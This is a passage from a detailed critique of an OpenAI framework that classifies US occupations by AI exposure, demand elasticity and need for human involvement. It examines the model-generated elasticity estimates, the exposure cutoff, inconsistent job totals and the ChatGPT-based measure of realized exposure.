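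On 10 August 2026, four months after OpenAI published the framework, the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts must give low-income people in civil cases an official record, by electronic recording if no court reporter is available (California Courts, *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable*, 2026). By November, some people in Los Angeles County could request official audio records of their hearings (Dangelantonio, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*, 2026).

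The ruling does not replace available reporters. Speech-to-text tools also often fill in for missing stenographers in other courtrooms, the Wall Street Journal (WSJ, 2026) reported in June. Still, California relaxed a requirement for human work because too few people could do it, and AI could contribute to such shortages in other fields. Gan points out that people may learn to evaluate work by first doing it themselves, so automating junior tasks could later reduce the supply of qualified reviewers. In an illustrative calculation, half of the eventual decline in senior staff has occurred about two decades after the first smaller cohort would have become senior, though no data yet exist to test this.

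Lawmakers can also tighten the rules. A 2026 bill in the Minnesota Legislature would require human oversight of court records made with AI. The Minnesota Legislative Coordinating Commission's *MN Human Oversight bill draft* defines oversight as review, verification and certification by a qualified court reporter, a transcriber or other authorized court staff. A person would have to review and certify each of these records, but that person would not have to be a court reporter. In physical work, Richmond notes that AI may let less experienced workers solve harder problems in the field, so a repair could still need someone on site, but not necessarily the most skilled technician.

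## Estimating whether lower prices create more work

A law that requires a lawyer's signature keeps some lawyers in work, but the number of lawyers depends on how much legal work clients want. The framework's third measure, demand elasticity, is how strongly demand responds to price. If the price of tax advice falls by 10% and clients buy 5% more of it, the elasticity is −0.5. Elasticity is normally negative because people buy more when prices fall, so economists often drop the minus sign. They call demand elastic if the resulting number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

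Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, uses a calculator factory as an example. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then become productive enough to make ten each, and the price falls. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the factory needs only one worker and fires the other nine. If the lower price leads customers to want, say, 150 a day, the factory needs fifteen workers.

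Technology companies often call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. The classic case is coal, whose consumption rose sharply after steam engines began to use it more efficiently. Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, gave a plainer explanation in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*: "It's just a downward sloping demand curve." But a downward slope only means that people buy more when the price falls. Employment grows only if they buy enough more to make up for the labor saved on each unit, and for many products with ordinary demand curves, they wouldn't.

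### When higher productivity adds jobs

Richmond combines the labor saved by higher productivity and the labor added by extra demand into a net employment effect. OpenAI has not published the formula, so the calculation below is a textbook reconstruction and may differ from OpenAI's.

If workers in an occupation spend 80% of their time on exposed tasks, and AI makes them 10% more productive on those tasks, then 80 of every 100 hours shrink to 72.7 (80 divided by 1.1) and the other 20 stay the same. The same output now takes 92.7 hours, so labor per unit of output falls by about 7.3%, a saving labeled g.

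The price may fall by less than g. Let k be the share of the saving that reaches the price, so that the price falls by k × g. If the size of the elasticity is |e|, customers then buy about k × |e| × g more. Employment is output multiplied by labor per unit, and for small changes the two percentages simply add up:

change in employment ≈ k|e|g − g = g(k|e| − 1)

Employment rises if k|e| is greater than 1, where k is the share of the saving that reaches customers and e is the price elasticity of demand. The break-even elasticity is therefore 1/k, which is 1 (the threshold Imas uses) if the whole saving reaches customers and 1.67 if 60% does.

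| Size of the elasticity | Change in employment if k = 1 | Change in employment if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.6% | −5.1% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −2.9% |
| 1.5 | +3.6% | −0.7% |

The approximation is off by less than a percentage point in each of these cases. An occupation with an elasticity of 1.5 grows if its employers pass on the whole saving to customers, but shrinks slightly if they pass on only 60% of it.

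k can be below 1 for two common reasons. First, employers may keep part of the saving as profit, especially if they have few competitors. Second, even in a competitive market, an occupation's pay is only part of the price customers pay. The price of a dental cleaning covers the dentist, the equipment and the rent as well as the hygienist's pay. If the hygienist's pay made up a third of the price, a 7.3% saving in the hygienist's time could lower the price by only about 2.4%. The break-even elasticity would then be 3.

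The share of the saving that reaches the price matters a great deal for the 12% of jobs that OpenAI thinks could grow. By the textbook formula, an occupation gains jobs only if that share is at least 1 divided by its elasticity. The scale on Richmond's chart of estimated elasticities ends at 1.8, which would require 56% of the saving to reach the price. An elasticity of 1.2 would require 83%. If OpenAI's calculation resembles this one, it must assume that customers receive most of the savings. Richmond does not discuss this assumption and often uses "lower cost" and "lower price" interchangeably.

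### How OpenAI estimated the elasticities

OpenAI asked a language model to estimate demand elasticities. Economists usually estimate these from records of prices and sales, but few such records exist for the output of a single occupation.

For each occupation, OpenAI compiled a profile from O\*NET with the job title, a description, the list of tasks, and several levels of work activities. The model first had to identify what the occupation produces, such as legal advice, restaurant service or public safety. It then had to assume that lower production costs cut the customer price of this output by 10%, with quality and scope unchanged, and estimate how much more buyers of all kinds, from households to government agencies, would purchase within two to three years. An estimated increase of 15% meant an elasticity of −1.5.

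OpenAI also told the model to give a larger estimate if a lower price would bring in new buyers, more frequent use or more customization, or would let people buy the service who could not afford it before. The model was to keep the estimate close to zero if something other than price determines the quantity, as with firefighting, where a lower price doesn't lead to more fires. Richmond's examples include emergencies, legal mandates, fixed staffing rules, public budgets, insurance reimbursement and licensing.

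Richmond gives numbers for only a few occupations and describes some others in words.

| Occupation | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Teachers | −0.3 to −0.45 |
| Childcare workers | −0.7 |
| Home health aides | −0.8 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | −0.8 |
| Firefighters | Among the least elastic |
| Physical therapists, editors, dental hygienists | "Somewhat elastic" |
| Graphic designers, software developers | Among the most elastic |

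The verbal descriptions don't fit the numbers very well. Richmond also names home health aides among the least elastic occupations, but their estimated elasticity of −0.8 is about twice the estimate for teachers. Software developers are among the most elastic, yet OpenAI's web article uses them as an example of jobs that will reorganize, a category for occupations whose demand is not elastic enough to absorb the productivity gains.

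The descriptions of the method also differ. GPT-5.4 made the estimates according to the main text, but the appendix on elasticity names GPT-5.4-mini, which seems from its name to be a smaller version. The appendix on methodology doesn't mention a model. It describes "structured rules" for job titles and descriptions that give lower values to health, care and public services and higher values to sales, travel and entertainment. As with the labels for human necessity, these rules may have been part of a prompt, but this is unclear.

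The main text and the appendix also differ on what the model estimated. In the main text, Richmond describes it as how demand for workers responds to a rise in productivity. According to the appendix, the model had to estimate only demand for the occupation's output. If the main text were right, the estimates would already include the labor saved by AI, and the net employment effect would subtract it a second time. The appendix is probably correct, because it is much more specific and fits the rest of the framework.

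### What the question leaves out

The model had to assume that quality stays the same, but better quality is one of the main ways AI could increase demand. A financial adviser using AI might answer clients the same evening or follow their accounts more closely for the same fee. Richmond acknowledges that AI may change quality, speed, convenience, customization and access, and that the framework only partly captures these changes. The estimates may therefore be too low for some occupations.

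A more basic difficulty is that many occupations don't sell anything to customers. Richmond's list of outputs includes "management oversight" and "administrative support", which most employers produce for their own use. A builder's customers, for example, pay a single price for a house, which covers the cost of bookkeeping. If AI makes that bookkeeping 10% cheaper, the price of the house hardly changes, so the effect on bookkeepers depends mainly on whether the builder now wants more detailed accounts. The model's estimate could reflect the builder's demand or that of customers shopping for bookkeeping services, and the two might have quite different elasticities. This uncertainty is greatest for office work, where exposure to AI tends to be high and the estimate has the most influence on an occupation's category.

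The pattern across occupations also partly reflects OpenAI's own judgment, because OpenAI told the model to keep estimates low for work that depends on public budgets or insurance. That instruction makes economic sense. A school district with a fixed number of classrooms won't open more just because lesson plans have become cheaper. But it means that low values for teachers and nurses would be weak evidence of what the model itself had learned about demand.

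It also seems to conflict with some examples in OpenAI's web article, which lists mental-health counselors and some other health professionals among the jobs that could grow, and suggests that clinicians with AI might provide more follow-up care. Licensing and insurance reimbursement limit much of this work, and both were on the list of reasons to keep an estimate near zero. The counselors may have received a high estimate anyway, because many people who want therapy can't afford it, but Richmond doesn't publish the number.

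Finally, the question was about a price cut of 10%. Demand may rise a lot after a first small cut but much less after later ones, once most people who want the product have it. A family that hires a tutor for two hours a week when the price drops a little will not hire one for forty hours when it drops by 90%. We therefore can't use an elasticity for a small change to predict what happens if AI makes a service nearly free, which Richmond raises as a possible long-run danger.

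### Checking the estimates against published research

Richmond writes that the estimates are "largely consistent" with those available in the economics literature, and gives two comparisons.

In the first, Richmond cites a 2013 paper by the economists David Autor and David Dorn for the observation that demand for manual work is often relatively inelastic. The model's estimates for home health aides, childcare workers and cleaners are consistent with this, at −0.7 to −0.8. Any estimate between 0 and −1 would also be consistent, so the comparison can confirm that the model was right to rate demand for these occupations as inelastic, but not that its numbers are accurate.

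In the second comparison, Richmond sets the model's elasticity of −0.3 to −0.45 for teachers beside a figure of −0.72, attributed to teachers in Wisconsin and taken from *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining* (Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg, 2025). That paper uses data from Pennsylvania. More importantly, its −0.72 measures something different from the model's elasticity.

Angerhofer and colleagues studied how unions affect teachers' pay and employment. They modeled each school district as dividing a fixed budget between teachers and everything else, such as buildings, computers and other staff. Using about 4,200 yearly observations of districts, they estimated that a district hires about 7% fewer teachers when teachers become 10% more expensive. The estimate was fairly stable, ranging from 6.8% to 8% depending on which differences between years, regions and districts they controlled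 for.

This is an elasticity of demand for teachers with respect to their cost. OpenAI's model had to estimate the elasticity of demand for schooling with respect to its price, but Angerhofer and colleagues did not estimate that. Their model fixes it at −1 by assuming that a district has a set budget, so if everything the district buys becomes 10% cheaper, it can buy about 11% more. Comparing −0.72 with −0.3 or −0.45 therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's estimates for teachers are right.

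The Pennsylvania figure could still help to answer the question behind the framework. Suppose AI saves 5% of the labor in each unit of teaching and teachers' pay doesn't change. For the district, teaching is in effect 5% cheaper, and the whole saving stays in its budget. With an elasticity of 0.72 and k equal to 1, the textbook formula gives 1.4% fewer teachers. With the language model's estimates, it gives 2.8% to 3.5% fewer, a decline at least twice as large.

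A gap of this size wouldn't change the direction of the effect for teachers, but it could for an occupation closer to break-even. If customers' true response were 1.15 and the model estimated 0.85, the framework would treat a growing occupation as a shrinking one.

All of the occupations in Richmond's two comparisons have estimates below 1. The 12% of jobs that could grow depends on occupations above 1, such as graphic designers, and Richmond offers no outside estimates for these. The closest thing to evidence is Chatterji's remark, reported by PYMNTS, that software development jobs have not shrunk as much as many people predicted. Elastic demand for software could explain this, but so could companies being slow to reorganize their work around AI or having many unfinished projects to begin with.

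### Can a language model measure demand?

Richmond describes the method as "in the spirit of" Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer's *GPT as a measurement tool* (2026), which presents some of the best evidence that language models can produce data for economists. Asirvatham works at OpenAI, Mokski did the research there, and Shleifer is an economist at Harvard. They state that OpenAI supported the research.

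GABRIEL is a software package for asking a GPT model the same question about thousands of texts, images or recordings, such as how populist a speech is on a scale from 0 to 100. Its developers compared the models' answers with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks taken from real research. The models were accurate across subjects, and their ratings were generally indistinguishable from those of human evaluators. Rewording a question made little difference to the answers.

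These results are encouraging for work such as judging speeches, and perhaps for deciding whether an occupation involves physical care. They are much less informative about elasticities. Asirvatham and colleagues say a good measurement has to be accurate, so that it agrees with an accepted benchmark, and direct, so that the answer comes from the material the researcher supplied and not from facts the model memorized or clues that merely correlate with the answer.

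An O\*NET profile of a graphic designer lists tasks like preparing layouts, but contains no prices, sales or customers. To estimate how buyers would respond to a lower price, the model has to draw on what it learned in training about design, advertising budgets and economics. Rating a speech for populism is different, because a careful reader can find the populism in the text. Richmond openly accepts that the model relies on outside knowledge, and describes the estimates as reflecting its "deduced understanding" of the labor market. But Asirvatham and colleagues designed their tests of directness to detect this kind of outside knowledge.

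A well-read economist could make a reasonable guess about the elasticity of demand for graphic design without any data, and would probably rank it above that of firefighting. The model may well rank occupations sensibly too, because it draws on similar general knowledge. Its exact numbers are more doubtful, and the framework relies on them because an occupation's elasticity, not just its rank, determines whether it falls above or below break-even.

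Asirvatham and colleagues distinguish judgments, such as how pessimistic a passage sounds, from facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the result of an election. The accuracy of judgments is usually measured against human ratings, while facts can be checked against an objective benchmark. Demand elasticity is a fact about what customers do, so the best test of an estimate is what happened to sales after prices changed. Even perfect agreement with a panel of economists would be weaker evidence.

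Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) explain in *Large Language Models* that researchers cannot assess a model's errors without a validation sample, a set of cases with known right answers. Choices that look harmless, such as which model to use or how to phrase the prompt, can then lead to very different results. OpenAI's choice between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini could therefore affect its estimates. Yin and colleagues found large differences of this kind in exposure scores, even though the model was shown the tasks it was scoring.

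The remedy that Ludwig and colleagues propose needs only a small validation sample, which researchers combine with the model's output to correct their estimates. For the framework, OpenAI could find reliable elasticities for the output of perhaps fifty occupations and compare them with the model's answers. Recent or unpublished estimates would make a better test than well-known ones, because a model that was trained on a famous paper about the demand for childcare could repeat its result without being good at estimating the demand for editing.

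Repeating the procedure with other models and prompts would be easier still. Asirvatham and colleagues calculate that rating 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes costs $3.46 with GPT-5 and 69 cents with GPT-5-mini. At similar prices, OpenAI could estimate all 921 elasticities many times and report how many jobs change category between runs. Unstable results would show that the 12% is too unreliable to use, though stable results wouldn't prove it accurate, since every run could share the same error.

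### OpenAI's caveat and the case for better data

Richmond acknowledges that these estimates are weak. The report calls elasticity "the least directly observed object in the current framework" and describes the values as "GPT-generated proxies" that cannot replace good causal evidence. Elsewhere it calls them "rough indicators" or a "price-response prior", meaning a starting assumption that should be revised as better data becomes available.

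The caveat is fair and covers most of what a critic would say, but the headline figures don't reflect it. Richmond puts the share of jobs that could grow at 12%, without giving a range or showing how the share would change if every elasticity were 0.2 higher or lower, so readers can't tell how much the caveat affects that number.

Fewer occupations will grow than the framework suggests if employers keep much of the savings from AI, or if an occupation's pay is a small part of the price. More could grow if AI makes services better or easier to get. Richmond adds that the framework doesn't fully capture changes in wages, the effects of one occupation on another, or demand in related industries. For example, cheaper architectural drawings might lead to more building and so more work for electricians, but the elasticity for electricians' own work would not reflect this.

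Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that two variables decide whether exposure to AI helps or harms workers: how buyers respond to price and how many tasks a job involves. Even if AI makes workers more productive and raises their wages, Imas argues, a sector can see massive layoffs if customers don't want more of what it produces. Yank-Jacobs (2026) reports in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that Imas has also called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time. Other economists told Yank-Jacobs that they shared this sense of urgency.

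Measuring real elasticities would take more than a record of prices and sales, because prices also respond to demand. If a design studio cuts its fees because clients have stopped calling, its figures may show prices and sales falling together, which could wrongly suggest that lower prices reduce demand. Researchers need cases in which the price changed for reasons unrelated to demand. The spread of AI may provide some of these cases if it lowers costs for some firms or regions earlier than for others. Companies could also vary their prices at random for a few months and share the results.

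Such data would be most useful for services that people buy directly and already have a price, such as tutoring, design, financial advice and therapy. These include several of OpenAI's examples of jobs that could grow, so a handful of good studies could test that category fairly soon. A building firm's accounts department would be harder to study because it doesn't charge a price that researchers could record.

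## How the measures produce the four categories

Richmond combines the measures in a flowchart with three yes-or-no questions. Each of the 921 occupations starts at the first question and stops once the answers determine its category.

1. Can AI do or speed up much of the work? Theoretical exposure decides this.
2. Does using AI probably reduce the number of workers the occupation needs? The net employment effect decides this, and it depends on demand elasticity.
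3. Could the work go on with much less human involvement? The human necessity label decides this.

| 1. Much of the work? | 2. Fewer workers? | 3. Much less human involvement? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Jobs with less immediate change |
| Yes | No | Doesn't matter | Jobs that grow with AI |
| Yes | Yes | No | Jobs that will reorganize |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Jobs at high automation risk |

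The largest category therefore depends only on exposure, which Richmond calls too blunt a measure to use by itself. An occupation below the exposure cutoff can't be classed as high automation risk, even if it has little need for a person and demand for its output is weak. Richmond says moderately exposed administrative jobs may face disruption, but this fits the flowchart only if those jobs are above the cutoff.

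The framework doesn't apply the question about human involvement to growing occupations, which is harder to justify. Extra demand creates jobs only if people do some of the extra work. In the European version, Richmond finds no strong need for a person in travel agents' work, but expects lower prices to increase demand for it. That makes sense if the productivity gain is small, since agents still do most of the planning. If software could plan the whole trip, it would also do most of the work created by extra demand.

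### Four occupations on the chart

Richmond also plots the occupations by exposure on the horizontal axis and net employment effect on the vertical axis. The net effect is the labor added by extra output minus the labor saved on existing output, for a 10% productivity gain on exposed tasks. The vertical axis is marked from −4% to +4%.

A vertical line at the exposure cutoff and a horizontal line at zero divide the chart into quadrants. Growing occupations are in the upper right. The lower right contains both jobs at high automation risk and jobs that will reorganize, and only the human necessity label separates them.

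The table shows how the calculation could work for data entry keyers, lawyers, software developers and janitors, four of the occupations named in the chart. The exposures and elasticities are hypothetical, and the textbook formula assumes that customers receive the whole saving.

| Occupation | Exposure | Size of the elasticity | Labor saved | Labor added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 90% | 0.6 | −8.2% | +4.9% | −3.3% |
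| Lawyers | 67% | 0.7 | −6.1% | +4.3% | −1.8% |
| Software developers | 72% | 1.5 | −6.5% | +9.8% | +3.3% |
| Janitors | 10% | 0.4 | −0.9% | +0.4% | −0.5% |

Data entry keyers are highly exposed to AI, and demand for their work doesn't grow enough to make up for the labor saved. The work also doesn't require a license, so the framework puts the occupation at high automation risk. Lawyers are also highly exposed, with too little growth in demand to offset the labor saved, but the law requires a person for much of what they do, so the framework puts them in the category of occupations that will reorganize.

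If demand is as elastic as in the table, the answer to the second question is no for software developers, which places them among the jobs that grow with AI. The first question settles the category for janitors, so their slightly negative net effect has no influence on it. That effect could hardly be large, because at 10% exposure a 10% productivity gain would save less than 1% of their labor. Occupations at the left of the chart must therefore be close to the zero line, while those at the right can be well above or below it.

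For highly exposed occupations, only the sign of the net effect matters. In the textbook formula, higher exposure makes the effect larger but doesn't change its sign, so the second question is whether demand is elastic enough to reach break-even. The size of the productivity gain doesn't change the sign either, as long as the elasticity stays the same. This helps OpenAI because nobody knows how large the gain will be, but it also means that an occupation expected to shrink by 0.1% gets the same answer as one expected to shrink by 4%.

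### From shares to jobs

The flowchart covers 147.9 million jobs. The last column of the table below shows how much labor a 10% productivity gain would save in each category, given the category's average exposure and assuming output stayed the same.

| Category | Share | Jobs | Labor saved for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at high automation risk | 18% | 27 million | 8.2% |
| Jobs that will reorganize | 24% | 35 million | 6.1% |
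| Jobs that grow with AI | 12% | 18 million | 6.6% |
| Jobs with less immediate change | 46% | 68 million | 2.5% |

The 27 million are all the jobs in the occupations at high automation risk, including those that would remain if the occupations shrank. To illustrate the difference between this total and the number of jobs lost, suppose a 10% productivity gain had a net effect of −4%, the lowest mark on the chart's axis, in every one of these occupations. They would lose about 1.1 million of their 27 million jobs. Under the same assumption, the occupations that will reorganize would lose 1.4 million of their 35 million jobs. The framework can't forecast job losses because it doesn't estimate how large the productivity gains will be or when they will come.

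Kollmeyer's MarketWatch article of 17 April 2026, *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, described 18% of jobs as at higher risk "of being eliminated" and added that reorganization or expansion was more likely among these jobs than outright losses. But the framework puts the jobs that will reorganize or grow in separate categories, outside the 18%.

The 24% figure also includes every job in its group of occupations. These occupations may employ fewer people, but the framework doesn't estimate how many fewer. Occupations in the 18% group may also employ fewer people, because the answer to the second question is yes for both groups. Together, the two groups contain 42% of jobs, or about 62 million, compared with 12% in occupations that could add workers.

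Richmond emphasizes that many highly exposed jobs are more likely to change or expand than to be automated immediately. This is fair, since two-thirds of those jobs are in the categories that will reorganize or grow. But by the same estimates, more than three-quarters of highly exposed jobs are in occupations that would need fewer workers, which a reader who sees only the 18% could easily miss.

Even the 46% of jobs could account for nearly a quarter of the labor that AI saves across all four categories. A saving of 2.5% across these 68 million jobs equals the work of about 1.7 million people. This saving is less visible because it is spread over so many jobs. For example, a restaurant that saves an hour a week on its staff schedule will rarely lay anyone off.

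### Fifteen hours or half a week?

Richmond gives two inconsistent values for the exposure cutoff. In the note to the chart, the cutoff is where "strongly AI-applicable" tasks take up roughly 15 hours of a 40-hour week, or 37.5%, but the line itself is labeled "Half-week cutoff", which would be 20 hours, or 50%.

Suppose a teacher spends 17 hours of a 40-hour week on exposed tasks. If the cutoff is 15 hours, teaching exceeds it and is placed among the jobs that will reorganize, because demand for teaching is inelastic and the work needs a person. If the cutoff is 20 hours, teaching goes into the category with less immediate change.

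Two clues suggest that the exposure cutoff is 50%. Richmond uses 50% in the European version because it best preserves the US division between less and more exposed occupations, but notes that it is not a literal transfer of the 15-hour reference. Also, OpenAI's three highly exposed categories contain 54% of jobs, close to the 57% of workers above 50% exposure in *Who Counts as Exposed?* with the 2023 ratings and full credit for added software. A 37.5% cutoff should have put more jobs in those categories, unless OpenAI's weighting of tasks by time lowered many of the scores.

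Both descriptions could be correct if "strongly AI-applicable" is a narrower measure than theoretical exposure. The 15 hours of strongly applicable tasks might then be part of about 20 hours of exposed tasks. Richmond doesn't define "strongly AI-applicable", so this is a guess.

Richmond also doesn't report how many jobs are close to the cutoff. If one occupation as large as fast food and counter workers crossed it, the 46% would become about 43% or 49%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), the US had 3.8 million of these workers in May 2024, equal to 2.6% of the jobs in OpenAI's flowchart.

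### Actual use and close calls

The US report's appendix includes actual ChatGPT use in the classification, and the main text adds a fourth question to the three above, about whether people already use AI meaningfully for the tasks. But the flowchart omits this question, and the written category definitions refer only to exposure, necessity and demand.

Richmond appears to have sorted the occupations by theoretical exposure. Average realized exposure is only 24% even for jobs at high automation risk, well below either version of the cutoff. Sorting by actual use would probably have moved most of these jobs into the category with less immediate change.

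Actual use could still have affected the size of the net effect without changing its sign, which would have left every occupation in the same category. Even this is unlikely, because the chart's axis extends to −4%, while at 24% exposure a 10% productivity gain could reduce employment by at most 2.2%, even if demand didn't grow. The ChatGPT data therefore probably played no part in the sorting, which makes them more useful as a check on it.

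The rules for borderline occupations are less clear. Richmond defines jobs at high automation risk to include those where the effect of demand is "ambiguous". But the definition of jobs with less immediate change covers any occupation whose measures don't yet point clearly to one outcome. A highly exposed occupation with uncertain demand could fit either definition, although the flowchart places it only in the high-risk category.

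The European version has a third rule. If an exposed occupation has no strong need for a person but its estimated decline is no more than 0.5%, Richmond places it among the jobs that will reorganize. If OpenAI did the same in the US, some of the 24% are jobs without a strong need for a person, and the 18% is smaller than it would be under the written definition.

These rules require elasticity estimates far more precise than a language model's guesses about demand. In the textbook formula, an occupation with 90% exposure breaks even at an elasticity of 1 and has a net effect of −0.5% at 0.94. If such an occupation doesn't need a person, it could be classified as at high automation risk with an elasticity of 0.93, as reorganizing at 0.95 and as growing at 1.01.

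### Three job totals and two percentages

OpenAI gives three different totals for the jobs it classified. The US report's introduction gives 153.7 million, which Richmond describes as 99.7% of US employment, but the report's flowchart gives 147.9 million. OpenAI's web article gives about 148 million in the text and 152 million in the flowchart.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 154.2 million wage and salary jobs in May 2024. The total of 153.7 million is 99.7% of that count, and the flowchart's 147.9 million is 96%, so the claim of nearly complete coverage applies to the larger total. The 5.8 million jobs missing from the flowchart may be in occupations for which OpenAI lacked one of the measures, but Richmond doesn't explain the gap.

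Neither total includes everyone who works. The Bureau's count omits the self-employed, people employed by private households and most of agriculture. Its 147.9 million jobs are 87% of the 170 million in a broader Bureau of Labor Statistics count for 2024. Leaving out the self-employed could matter for services such as tutoring and graphic design, where people can easily work for themselves.

OpenAI also had to divide some official job counts between occupations, because the Bureau publishes figures for about 830 occupations and the framework has 921. For example, the Bureau counts 4 million home health and personal care aides together, while Richmond treats them as two occupations. The split affects the headline shares only if the two land in different categories. Richmond doesn't explain how OpenAI made these divisions.

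Richmond gives the share of jobs that will reorganize as 24% in the summary and 25% in the main text, a difference of about 1.5 million jobs. The unrounded figure may be close to 24.5%, which rounds to 25%. With 25%, the four shares add up to 101%, so OpenAI may have used 24% elsewhere to make the total 100%.

These discrepancies don't change the overall conclusions. If the 18% applied to 153.7 million jobs, 27.7 million would be at high automation risk instead of 26.6 million. The exposure cutoff and the demand estimates are larger sources of uncertainty.

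### Occupations that change category

The examples are less consistent than the totals. The table adds Kollmeyer's article to the conflicting examples from Axios and OpenAI.

| Occupation | Axios, 16 April | Kollmeyer, 17 April | OpenAI, 25 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | High automation risk | High automation risk | High automation risk, for some roles |
| Lawyers | Not mentioned | Reorganize | Reorganize |
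| Software developers | Grow | Grow | Reorganize |
| Teachers | Less immediate change | Less immediate change | Reorganize |

The rules suggest that the news reports are right about software developers, because the estimated demand for their work is among the most elastic. OpenAI's article could be right if employers keep much of the saving, which would raise the elasticity needed to break even. But the article calls developers only a "plausible" example of jobs that will reorganize, so the example may not be based on the framework's category for them.

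Teachers' low elasticity rules out growth, and the need for a person in their work rules out high automation risk, so their exposure determines whether they belong with the jobs that will reorganize or those with less immediate change. In the US report's introduction, Richmond lists teachers, nurses and accountants as exposed occupations that may remain human-led. That would fit the jobs that will reorganize, but both news reports put teaching among the jobs with less immediate change.

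According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, public employers had about 2.7 million elementary, middle and secondary school teachers in May 2024, not counting special education and some career and technical teachers. These teachers hold 1.8% of the jobs in OpenAI's flowchart, so moving all of them across the cutoff would change both the 24% and the 46% shares by nearly two percentage points.

### The missing list of occupations

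A list showing the category of each occupation would settle these cases, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers OpenAI's economic data for download, but the download page does not mention such a list.

Outside researchers can reconstruct only part of the sorting. They can approximate the answers to the first question from the 2023 task ratings and the official job counts. To answer the other two questions, they would need OpenAI's elasticity estimates and human necessity labels, which Richmond gives for only a few occupations.

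Without the list, a bookkeeper or a paralegal can't reliably look up their job. A state labor department can't count how many of its residents work in occupations at high automation risk, although Richmond recommends local monitoring of these jobs. Researchers can't test how much the shares would change if the exposure cutoff moved from 37.5% to 50%.

The lack of published categories for each occupation will matter more as employment data accumulate. If some office occupations have shrunk and others have grown by 2028, researchers testing the framework would need to know which category each was in beforehand. OpenAI can make this comparison itself, but outsiders would have to trust that it hadn't reclassified any occupations in the meantime. Publishing the April 2026 categories, even though they are uncertain, would remove that problem.

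## Checking the categories against ChatGPT use

OpenAI probably didn't use the ChatGPT data to sort the occupations, so the data can serve as a check on the result. If AI puts more pressure on some jobs, people may already be using it more for the tasks in those jobs. Richmond tests this with *realized exposure*, the share of an occupation's task time that AI could affect and that also appears in work-related ChatGPT use. OpenAI calls the gap between theoretical and realized exposure the *capability overhang*.

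### From conversations to realized exposure

The data come from consumer ChatGPT accounts in the second half of 2025. OpenAI picks out the conversations that seem to be about work and links them to types of task in O\*NET. Richmond only outlines these steps, but the framework may well use the same system as OpenAI's public usage data. For those data, OpenAI uses a language model to classify whether a message is likely part of someone's work, as with "Rewrite this HR complaint" but not "does ice reduce pimples?" The model also matches each message to one of 332 work activities, such as "Calculate financial data", or to none.

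For each type of task, Richmond compares its share of the work-related conversations with its share of all the hours Americans work. Suppose a task takes up 1% of working hours. If it also makes up 1% of the conversations, it appears at its expected rate, and Richmond treats it as fully realized. If it makes up only 0.5%, it is half realized. A task that makes up 5% still counts as fully realized, because Richmond caps the ratio at one. As a formula:

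realized exposure = the sum, over all exposed tasks, of (share of the job's time) × (share of conversations ÷ share of US working hours, at most 1)

The hypothetical office assistant from the discussion of theoretical exposure has 28 exposed hours in a 40-hour week. The rates of use below are also hypothetical.

| Exposed task | Hours per week | Use relative to the expected rate | Hours that count as realized |
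|---|---|---|---|
| Write and edit letters and emails | 6 | 8 times | 6 |
| Find answers in company records | 10 | One-fifth | 2 |
| Summarize long contracts | 12 | Half | 6 |

The realized hours add up to 14 of 40, so the assistant's realized exposure is 35%. Theoretical exposure is 70%, which leaves a capability overhang of 35 percentage points. Without the cap, the letters and emails alone would count as 48 hours, more than the whole 40-hour week.

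### What a fully realized task means

A task can be fully realized even if few workers use ChatGPT for it, because the measure compares shares. If everyone sent twice as many messages about the same things, no share would change, and neither would realized exposure. A realized exposure of 25% in the first version therefore does not mean that workers use ChatGPT for ten hours of a 40-hour week. Richmond plans to index later updates to the late-2025 level so that they can show growth.

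Low realized exposure mainly means that people use ChatGPT for a narrow range of the tasks it could help with. In OpenAI's data, AI could affect an average of about 54% of the time in US jobs, but only about a quarter of that exposed time counts as realized. If people spread their conversations over the exposed tasks in proportion to working hours, each task would appear at nearly twice its expected rate, and the capability overhang would be zero even if only one worker in a hundred used ChatGPT. Despite its name, the overhang is therefore a poor guide to how much more work AI could take on.

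The method also does not observe or infer users' occupations. Richmond writes that it connects conversations to occupations only through their tasks. If a restaurant owner asks ChatGPT to help reconcile the month's accounts, the conversation can raise the realized exposure of bookkeepers, even if no bookkeeper uses ChatGPT. This could still be an early warning for bookkeepers, since the owner might otherwise have paid one, but it doesn't show what bookkeepers themselves do. Such cases seem to be common. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation.

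It is also hard to tell which task a conversation belongs to without knowing the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that more than 15% of conversations in an earlier set of ChatGPT data were classified as "Edit written materials or documents," but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this task in O\*NET. A lawyer's request to polish a brief and a scientist's request to polish a paper may both be classified this way, although O\*NET treats their editing as part of drafting legal documents or writing up research.

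The cap makes this problem worse. If only 2.4% of workers have editing on their task lists, it can account for at most 2.4% of working hours. At 15% of conversations, editing would appear at more than six times its expected rate, and Richmond's formula would leave out over four-fifths of those conversations. The omitted conversations would add nothing to the realized exposure of lawyers' or scientists' own writing tasks. If the late-2025 data have the same flaw, the framework understates use in occupations with specialized task descriptions.

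The data also leave out company accounts. OpenAI warns that its public figures, which also exclude them, probably understate business use. The undercount may be largest in fields such as law and finance, where confidentiality gives employers a reason to keep staff off personal accounts.

### The 22 occupational groups

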